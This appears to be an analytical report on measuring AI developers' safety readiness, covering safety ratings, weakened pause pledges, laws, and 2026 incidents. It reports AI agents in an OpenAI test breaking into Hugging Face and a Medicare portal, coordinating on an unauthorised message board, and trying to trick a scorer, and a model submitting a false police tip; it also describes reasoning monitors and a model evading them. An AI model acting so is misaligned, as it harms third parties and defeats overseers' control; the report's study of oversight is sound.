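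Most risk thresholds rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI sets a more exact threshold for AI that improves AI, which is a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company scored above 10% for measurable limits on misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Google DeepMind did better on security because it matches its capability thresholds to levels on a security scale from the research organisation RAND.

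The median score for measures against loss of control, meaning a model that acts against its developer's wishes, was also low, at 6%. No company scored above 10% for looking for new kinds of risk before release. This matters because a framework that handles known dangers perfectly could still leave the company unready for a new one.

### What a document score leaves out

The first limitation Stelling and colleagues list is that companies may not do what they promise, which is a problem for any assessment based on public documents. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. In most cases, only outside auditors with access to a company could tell whether it follows its framework.

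The score can also change when nothing inside the company does. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind named three councils that oversaw its decisions. In version 3.0 it replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", and its governance score fell. The councils may still meet as before, but outsiders can no longer ask a named council what it decided.

The study also does not measure whether a practice is any good. A company can score well for defining a capability threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an audit even if the auditor lacks the expertise. Scoring involves judgement too, particularly in deciding between 25% and 50%.

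Differences of a few points therefore mean little. In the study's main results, OpenAI leads Meta on risk analysis by 28% to 27%, but in the detailed tables at the back, Meta leads by 30% to 25%. The tables also give slightly different overall totals, with 35% for Anthropic and 52% for the peer ceiling. Discrepancies of this size could erase Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI, but not the gap between Anthropic's 34% and the median of 18%.

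### Asking experts for a grade

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, published in July, covers nine companies. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the edition does not cover OpenAI's conduct later that summer. The institute drew on public material, such as research papers, test reports and news articles, and on answers to a survey it sent to the companies. Seven researchers and governance specialists then graded the companies in six domains containing 37 indicators.

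Several domains score what companies do as well as what they promise. "Current harms" includes how models perform on safety tests designed by other organisations. "Risk assessment" covers the tests a company ran on its current models, including whether outsiders could test them before release. "Governance and accountability" includes how a company has treated employees who raised concerns. The remaining domains are safety frameworks, information sharing and existential safety, meaning preparation for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

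The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the full report on the previous edition, explains how grading works. Reviewers give each company a letter grade from A+ to F in a domain, which is converted to a number from 4.3 to 0. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator within the domain. Not every reviewer grades every domain, but each domain needs at least three graders. A company's domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

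| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
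| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

Existential safety is the weakest domain. The accompanying summary lists the best grade there as C-, but no company in the table scores above D+. Reviewers acknowledged some constructive efforts, such as Google DeepMind's commitments to monitor its models, but called them "entirely inadequate". They also doubted two popular lines of research, which try to read a model's intentions from its inner workings or its written reasoning, arguing that detecting a problem does not prevent it.

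A reader who cares mostly about extreme risks will find the overall grade misleading. Anthropic's letters in the six domains are C+ for risk assessment, B- for current harms, B- for safety frameworks, D+ for existential safety, B for governance and B+ for information sharing. With equal weights, they average

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55.

Anthropic's published score is 2.66. The institute evidently rounds down when it turns scores into letters, so this counts as a C+, which starts at 2.3, although it is much closer to the 2.7 of a B-. This rounding explains why averaging the letters gives a slightly lower result.

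Now let existential safety count for half of the total and the other five domains share the rest. Those five average 2.8, so Anthropic's score becomes

0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 2.05.

That is a C. On the same basis, OpenAI falls from 2.10 to 1.78 and Google DeepMind from 1.95 to 1.57. The order of the three stays the same, so the choice of weights matters much less for deciding which company is the most careful than for deciding whether any of them is careful enough.

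### How far to trust the panel

The two methods can rate the same company very differently. xAI promised in its framework to protect whistleblowers, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for a culture of speaking up. But the panel gave xAI an F for governance, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. A score based only on documents would also leave out what a company does in practice. The institute judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but added that Meta was enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism of the company.

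SaferAI's scorers and the panel found the same weakness at OpenAI. SaferAI's scorers gave the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews dangerous capabilities, 90% as an advisory committee but only 50% for its power to challenge management, because OpenAI's leaders can decide without it. The panel's first recommendation to OpenAI was to remove the leaders' power to override the group.

The panel's judgement is harder to check than SaferAI's because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Outsiders can't tell whether a C came from seven people who agreed or from a split between B and D. With so few graders, a couple of them can also change a company's overall grade. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28. If only three people graded a domain, two of them lowering their grades by one step would be enough to cause that drop.

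The graders are not a neutral sample of opinion either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent panellists share its concerns. Some of the indicators reflect these views. In the 2025 edition, one indicator was whether a company had endorsed the Future of Life Institute's own statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The head of a very careful company could still disagree with that statement. A strict panel probably lowers every company's grade without changing the order much, so the ranking is more reliable than the grades themselves.

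Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises open models, since its customers can download the weights and build in the controls they need. The objection is fair for some indicators, because no developer can monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. But a developer of open models can publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy as easily as any other developer, and Mistral had promised the framework in connection with the Seoul summit.

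The two ratings rank the five companies they share in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because the ratings are not independent. In 2025 the panel used SaferAI's indicators for the safety frameworks domain, though it gave its own grades, and both methods rely heavily on what companies choose to publish. Despite the shared indicators, SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas the panel that year gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its framework and Meta a D+. AI Lab Watch, a third rating, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% overall.

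### What a flat score means

The index appears roughly twice a year, and the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the Summer 2026 edition as current in early December 2026. The top three companies' scores hardly changed between the last two editions, while their models became much more capable. Anthropic's score fell by 0.01, OpenAI's by 0.03 and Google DeepMind's by 0.07.

A flat score means that companies' readiness fell if reviewers held them to a fixed standard, because they were doing about as much as before while the danger grew. But if reviewers expected more of companies as the models improved, the companies were keeping up. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers grading scales with absolute standards in 2025, which suggests a fixed standard. Still, words like "credible" and "robust" leave room for expectations to rise, and an expert who has just read about a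 more dangerous model may well expect more.

Some reviewers have in mind a target that stays fixed as AI becomes more capable. In a comment on the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 results, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, asked companies to show that they could reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in 100 million, as for nuclear reactors. No one can yet measure that risk well enough to apply the target.

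The institute could measure how far the standard has moved by giving reviewers some of the old evidence again, without dates or company names, mixed in with the new. If a set of practices that earned a B in 2025 now earned a C+, the difference would show how much stricter the panel had become. Full anonymity would be difficult because an expert will recognise most companies from their practices, but even a partial test would help.

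An unchanged total can also hide rises and falls in individual domains. Anthropic's grade fell from B to C+ in risk assessment and from A- to B+ in information sharing, while its grades in the other four domains rose. The fall in risk assessment probably matters most for a release decision, because that domain covers whether the company tests its models properly.

Changes in the index itself complicate the comparison further. The number of indicators rose from 35 to 37, and two reviewers left while one joined. Meta answered the company survey in 2026 but not in 2025, and its score rose by 0.22. xAI did the reverse, and its score fell by 0.52. Answering gives reviewers more to credit, and in 2025 it was itself an indicator. Some of Meta's gain may therefore come from answering the survey, though the institute would reasonably reply that openness is part of what it wants to encourage.

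### Promises to pause

A pause commitment is a company's promise to stop training or releasing models if it cannot make them safe enough. It is the part of a safety framework that would cost the company most to keep. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own.

The earlier pledges were already less firm than they sounded. Stelling and colleagues examined version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. In it, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if it could not meet its own safeguards. For models already in use, it promised only to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Anthropic also said it might lower its own requirements if a rival had reached the same dangerous capability without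 equivalent safeguards, reasoning that it would then add little to the risk. In that case it would publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Other companies had similar conditions. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than a rival's might never reach it. OpenAI added a clause about competitors after its first framework, and Google DeepMind added one in version 3.0. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places between February and August 2025 and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

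Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues note that, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, the company explained the change at length in public. They cite a post in which Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky argues that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If a test result would automatically stop a company's main project, everyone involved has a reason to design a test that the model will pass. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which warns that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when its competitors carry on with weaker safeguards.

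This argument has some merit, because a leading company achieves less by pausing when its rivals are close behind. If the nearest rival is three months behind, the pause delays more capable models by about three months, after which a possibly less careful company takes the lead.

The panel's reviewers were not persuaded and described the changes as moving the goalposts. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse its decision. Russell said that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That claim goes beyond the evidence, because withdrawing a promise to stop leaves a company free to continue but doesn't show that it plans to release something unsafe.

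The critics' better argument is that accepted risk can compound when each company's standard depends on its rivals'. Suppose two companies take turns to release models, and each allows itself 10% more risk than the other did last time. After eight releases the accepted risk has more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), although neither company has ever done anything much worse than its rival. A promise that does not depend on rivals can stop this. An agreement between companies, or a law, could stop it with less disadvantage to whoever stops first, but until one exists, only a unilateral promise can. Several of the companies that weakened their pledges have meanwhile publicly called for a pause.

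Neither rating registers the change very well. In SaferAI's scheme, the policy on pausing counts for 20% of one part of risk analysis. That part is worth 65% of the dimension, which is itself a quarter of the total. The weight of the pause policy is therefore

0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 3.25%.

Anthropic had a mark of 50% for it under version 2.2. If that mark had fallen to zero and nothing else had changed, the company's total would have dropped by only 1.6 points, from about 34% to just under 33%. The panel, which had evidence from after the change, raised Anthropic's grade for its safety framework from C+ to B-. Other parts of the framework may well have improved enough to justify that. But a reader who followed only the grade would not know that the company had withdrawn its best-known promise.

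Anyone who scores frameworks over time should list each commitment that a company removes or weakens, with the date, the company's stated reason and what it was about to release. The upcoming release can be revealing. For example, Stelling and colleagues report that Anthropic relaxed its security standard against certain insiders one week before it released Claude Opus 4, which had to meet that standard. A company may have a sound reason for such a change, but an assessor should want to see it in writing.

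### What the law requires

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents but now have legal force for some companies. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear.

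The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which obliges it to write a framework that meets stated criteria for risk management and give it to the EU's AI Office to read. California, by contrast, makes companies publish their frameworks and holds them to what they wrote.

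California's fines for broken promises also give companies a reason to make vague ones. A company that promises to pause at a measurable threshold can be caught breaking that promise, while one that says it "may" pause "as appropriate" has committed to almost nothing. SaferAI's scoring encourages firm commitments by giving them more credit, but the only penalty for a poor score is some embarrassment. The EU's criteria could do more if the AI Office insists on them. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that companies still fell short of the code on basics such as independent oversight and measurable thresholds.

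The laws also complicate assessment, because a company may now have more than one framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. Assessors who want to know what a court or regulator could enforce may need to score the compliance framework. Either way, they should state which document they scored.

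## Checking a developer's readiness against its conduct

Outsiders can test a written promise once something happens that should trigger it. Before looking at what the company did, an assessor should note each promise's trigger, the action promised, the deadline, who decides, and what evidence would show that the company acted. Doing this first makes it harder to read a promise too kindly or too harshly once the outcome is known. The assessor should also record anything the promise leaves out, because without a deadline, for example, there is no way to judge whether the company acted late.

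The events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 are unusually well documented. Within two months, its models attacked another company's systems during a test, and a different model reached the highest danger level in OpenAI's safety framework.

### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold significantly adds to an existing route to severe harm. In cybersecurity, for example, it might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new route with no ready precedent. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of the following:

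- find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's framework bars it from releasing a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not specified what those safeguards would be, so it promised to "halt further development" of any model that reached Critical until it had. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

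The Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and appoints the group's members. Only the board can overrule the chief executive, so an assessor should look for any sign that it has.

A second document from May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company intends to comply with Californian and EU law. OpenAI promises to look for safety incidents through automated monitoring, employees' reports and other channels, to alert the right internal teams, and to notify authorities within the legal deadlines. The framework sets no time limits of its own for detecting incidents or alerting teams.

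*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique from April 2025, had already called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse. When OpenAI revised the framework, it also gave safety drills a lower priority and relied more on continuous simulated attacks on its defences. That choice looks worse in hindsight, because drills also test whether people respond properly to a warning.

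### The summer in order

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, AI agents compromised its systems while OpenAI was testing how well two of its own models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on both to measure the most they could do. Most of these dates come from an OpenAI technical report and the company's announcements, including *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

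| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message on what becomes an unauthorised message board |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5–8 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, rebuilds the affected system and resumes testing |
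| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI gets an alert, connects it to Hugging Face and publicly admits responsibility |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause and new safeguards |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run |
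| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

The warnings before July count heavily against OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the alert of 27 June. The leaders who dealt with the outage a week later did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen activity on it in late May. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in a blog post published the same day.

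The test was also badly designed for such persistent models. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from those 198. OpenAI has since begun rewarding models for recognising a broken or impossible task and stopping.

In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. Without the prompt, outsiders can't tell how much its instructions contributed to the attack.

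OpenAI also changed who assesses catastrophic risk that summer. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which judged whether models posed such risks and designed ways to contain them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes the company's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI says the research leaders for each kind of risk report to its head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in several existing teams now share the work.

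The Next Web gives arguments for both readings. Specialists who sit with the engineers may get warnings acted on faster than a central team that only writes assessments, but no single team now sees all the risks, and outsiders have no named team to hold responsible for a decision. The change is weak evidence by itself, because the Safety Advisory Group still does the formal review. However, the Hugging Face incident involved both poor security and agents cooperating in ways nobody intended, and a company that divides risks by subject could miss such a combination. The late-May observation failed to reach the right people even before the change, so having a central team did not prevent that problem either.

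### Whether the threshold triggered the promised action

OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August and published it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It acted on doubt instead of waiting for proof, which counts strongly in its favor. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios thought this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns.

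| What OpenAI wrote | What it did | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development at Critical until it has specified safeguards | Paused the Astra work that fell short of new security controls and continued the rest | Partly |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation) | Was still working on the update 11 days after it could no longer rule out Critical | Late |
| Release only with sufficient safeguards | Judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, then released it two days later | Yes, by its own judgement |
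| Detect incidents and alert the right teams | Did not stop the evaluations after the signs in late May and on 27 June | No |

OpenAI could argue that it kept the first promise in full, because the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified the safeguards, and OpenAI listed new controls in the same announcement. But on that reading, a halt of one afternoon would satisfy the promise, so keeping it proves little.

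The two-week pause is also hard to score. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, while its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The company gave the length of the pause but no start or end date, and it cited both Astra and Hugging Face as reasons. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Yet on 1 September it said the pause followed that incident. The cause matters because a company that pauses after a public embarrassment might not pause when a model crosses a threshold in private.

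OpenAI may also have applied the threshold too late. It called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, but its technical report describes the July agents finding new flaws and successfully attacking "hardened production environments" without human direction. That seems very similar to the second Critical ability. OpenAI could reply that this took hundreds of agents working together, with far more computing power than customers can use. That reply is not fully convincing, because OpenAI's framework calls for tests that approximate the most an attacker could get out of a model. An assessor should ask how OpenAI rated the research model before the test and whether it reconsidered afterwards.

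Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the slowdown as consistent with what the company had always promised, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That is fair in Astra's case, because the written threshold helped to delay a flagship product by several weeks, and a company that ignored its framework would not have announced the problem. The framework did much less to make the testing safe. Testing can be riskier than release because a developer has to lower a model's safeguards to find out how dangerous it is, but OpenAI had planned more carefully for the release.

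### The new safeguards and what they cost

OpenAI now runs automated detectors on a model's internal activity while the model works. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI has also isolated its test environments more strictly and restricted their internet access.

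OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the inference it covers (inference means running a model rather than training it). If monitored inference made up half of a project's computing, monitoring would raise the project's total by 10%. The monitoring needs this computing for as long as it runs, so an assessor can check in a year whether OpenAI is still providing it. Experts told Fortune that investigating the July incident had probably used another $4 million to $15 million of computing.

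The monitoring is an improvement, but there is less evidence that it works than OpenAI's account suggests. No such monitors ran on the July evaluations. OpenAI reports that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used the incident to make a monitor better at recognising that kind of behaviour. If the current system benefited from this, OpenAI was partly testing the system on examples it had learned from.

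Forlini notes that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that a model's written reasoning is not always an accurate guide to its goals. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to write down anything incriminating. When told to evade the monitors in tests, Astra sometimes succeeded. Monitoring written reasoning might have caught the July agents, but it could therefore be less reliable for Astra.

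However, OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra behaves better. In a simulated version of the hacking test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits systems in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, up from 59%. The framework requires OpenAI to set a target for each safeguard, but the announcement gives no target for the 91.5%, so readers can't tell whether the improvement was enough.

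### How long companies took to notice and to tell

Incidents also show how quickly a company notices trouble and warns the people affected. Two intervals capture most of this:

- detection time = date the company recognises the incident − date of the event
- notification time = date it tells the affected party − date it recognises the incident

Agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, and on 20 July it linked the alert to Hugging Face and contacted the company. OpenAI therefore took nine days to detect the intrusion, then less than a day to notify Hugging Face. The notice came too late to help much, since Hugging Face had already found, stopped and disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI had even written to Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

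The measured time to recognition depends on the starting date. Recognition took 55 days from the agents' first unauthorised internet access on 26 May, but 23 days from the alert of 27 June. Staff had seen some of this behaviour within days, so most of the delay was in understanding what it meant. An assessor should therefore record the first signal separately from the date of recognition.

Developer readiness includes the ability to stop a system, so a third useful interval is how long a developer takes after an alert to shut down all known versions of it. OpenAI, one of the world's best-resourced AI companies, stopped the test shortly after investigating the alert of 19 July, but it did not find and shut down the last known version from the research model's family until 29 July, ten days after the alert.

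An OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), this happened on 18 June, and OpenAI notified the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days later. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the model accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to Altman about the slow disclosure, and that three other government systems may also have been affected.

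Those 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to detect the breach and the time it took to notify the agency, and judging what went wrong requires knowing how long each took. If OpenAI recognised the breach on 1 August, detection took 44 days and notification another 40, a delay that would be hard to excuse. If it recognised the breach only on 8 September, it told the agency within two days, and the fault would lie almost wholly in its monitoring. A regulator should require every report to give the dates of detection and notification. Quick detection would also have had a wider benefit, since the access came more than three weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

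Anthropic had a smaller but similar failure in July, when its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) report that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic described the impact of this and similar incidents as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

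| Case | Event | Company told the affected party | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | 84 days |
| Police tip | July | About two months later | About 60 days |

These intervals need a baseline, such as how quickly other organisations disclose incidents, though that can be a low standard. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports on an audit of the agency that OpenAI notified. The agency reported 165 data breaches to Australia's privacy regulator over seven years, including 117 (71%) that it reported at least 50 days after learning of them. OpenAI's 84 days run from the event rather than from when it was discovered, so the figures are not directly comparable, but slow disclosure is not limited to AI companies.

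A fixed target based on how fast the harm grows is better. At Hugging Face, the agents went from first running code to wide access in about a day. With a 24-hour target, detection after nine days (216 hours) scores 24/216, or 0.11 out of 1. Detection and a pause within an hour, as OpenAI now intends, would score 1. A false tip does damage more slowly, so a few days might be a reasonable target in that case.

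### When more incidents are a good sign

Better detection of incidents can make a company's or a country's record look worse, especially if the company publishes what it finds. Suppose company A has 40 incidents in a year and finds half of them, while company B has 100 and finds a tenth. A reports 20 and B reports 10, so B looks twice as safe even though it had two and a half times as many incidents.

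In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. These disclosures raised the industry's count of known incidents, but they do not show that models had suddenly become more dangerous. If regulators, customers and journalists punish the company that reports the most incidents, they give every company a reason to stop looking for them.

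One remedy is to measure how well the company detects violations. An auditor can plant 50 harmless imitation violations in a test environment without telling the monitoring staff. If the staff find 40, their detection rate is roughly 80%, so if they have found 20 real incidents, the true total is probably about 25. This estimate works only if the planted violations are about as hard to spot as real ones.

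Another is to have two teams search the same logs independently. If the company finds *a* incidents, outsiders find *b*, and *c* appear on both lists, the total is roughly

*a* × *b* / *c*.

If one team finds 20 incidents, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25 different incidents, so about five remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations.

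Recording who found each incident first also helps. Hugging Face found the July intrusion before OpenAI understood it, which reflects worse on OpenAI than finding the mistake itself would have. By the same test, OpenAI deserves some credit for telling the Australian government about the Medicare access, and Anthropic deserves some for reporting the false tip, though both did so late. Severity needs to be recorded separately; otherwise a break-in would count the same as a piece of spam.

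### Outside checks

The value of an outside check depends on its terms, so the assessor needs to know who chose the reviewers, who set the scope, what the reviewers could see, and whether they could publish without the company's approval.

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and published their own report. OpenAI redacted some material, but the investigators said that none of it mattered to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. METR called the arrangement an excellent precedent.

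Access was therefore good, but OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 7 to 13 July, as Greenblatt (2026) points out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. This excluded most of the earlier warnings and everything OpenAI did after the attack, which matter more than the agents' tactics for judging its readiness.

Even so, the investigators corrected an important part of OpenAI's account. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mostly trying to learn how to trick the automated scorer into accepting them. A company that believed the first explanation might only have hidden the solutions better. Before these findings came out, The Decoder reported that METR was urging independent investigations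 into the root causes of such incidents.

Public authorities can demand evidence that a company would not volunteer. CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general had asked OpenAI for more details and Alabama's had issued a subpoena.

Regular audits could soon add to these one-off checks. The White House announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

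On 1 January an assessor will be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor. Hiring one should earn little credit by itself, because the auditor may not yet have examined anything. A company could also agree the scope of its audit before the standards exist, because of the order of the deadlines. More useful evidence would be an auditor's published finding that a control failed, followed by the date the company fixed it.

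### Whether staff can speak

Employees often see a problem before any auditor does, as an OpenAI team did in late May. OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework that any employee can raise concerns about violations and that it will investigate them. Employees may also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. What happens to employees who use these rights is a better indicator of readiness than the written policy.

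OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, is relevant to its readiness. The company announced on 9 October that it had fired them for a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

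The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly right. An AI company has to protect some information, and a researcher can break a reasonable rule for a good reason. To decide between the accounts, an outsider would need to see what the researchers shared, what the policy allowed, and how OpenAI had treated comparable breaches unrelated to safety. Until then, an assessor should record the case as disputed instead of scoring it as proof of retaliation or misconduct.

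The effect of the dismissals on colleagues is easier to measure, and it matters even if every dismissal was justified. If other researchers now hesitate to answer an outside evaluator's questions, outside checks on OpenAI have become weaker. An independent body could survey safety staff anonymously each year, asking whether they had held back a concern or avoided speaking to an evaluator, and publish the results by company. The number of formal complaints would be a poor substitute, since it might fall because staff had less to complain about or because they had become afraid to complain.

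## Building indicators of a society's capacity

No country has a safety framework that outsiders could grade, so an assessor has to work from statistics about hospitals, businesses, laws and government offices, most of them collected for other purposes. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which Gandhi and colleagues published in September 2025, is a procedure for choosing among those statistics and organising them around a particular AI risk. They adapted it from research on disasters and infrastructure, where planners also have to judge how well a community would cope before anything has happened.

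### From a risk to a set of indicators

The assessor first picks a risk. Gandhi and colleagues used two, the misuse of advanced AI for cyberattacks and for chemical or biological attacks. Developers already had capability thresholds for both.

The assessor then defines vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity for that risk. For a biological attack, crowded cities and active terrorist groups make a country more vulnerable. Disease surveillance and medics trained to treat contaminated patients add to its coping capacity. Rules that make suppliers check who is buying synthetic DNA add to its adaptive capacity.

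Few of these things can be measured directly, so the assessor needs indicators. Gandhi and colleagues suggest infant mortality for the health of the population, hospital beds per person for the capacity of the health service, and the use of internet banking for reliance on digital services. Each choice depends on a theory of cause and effect. Infant mortality, for example, is a good indicator only to the extent that countries where few babies die tend to have healthier people in general.

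The data can come from existing statistics, questionnaires for officials or outside experts, or a mixture of these. Officials know the most but have a reason to overrate their own departments. The assessor then compares the results with a baseline and reports them as scores or as labels such as "high readiness".

### Where the categories overlap

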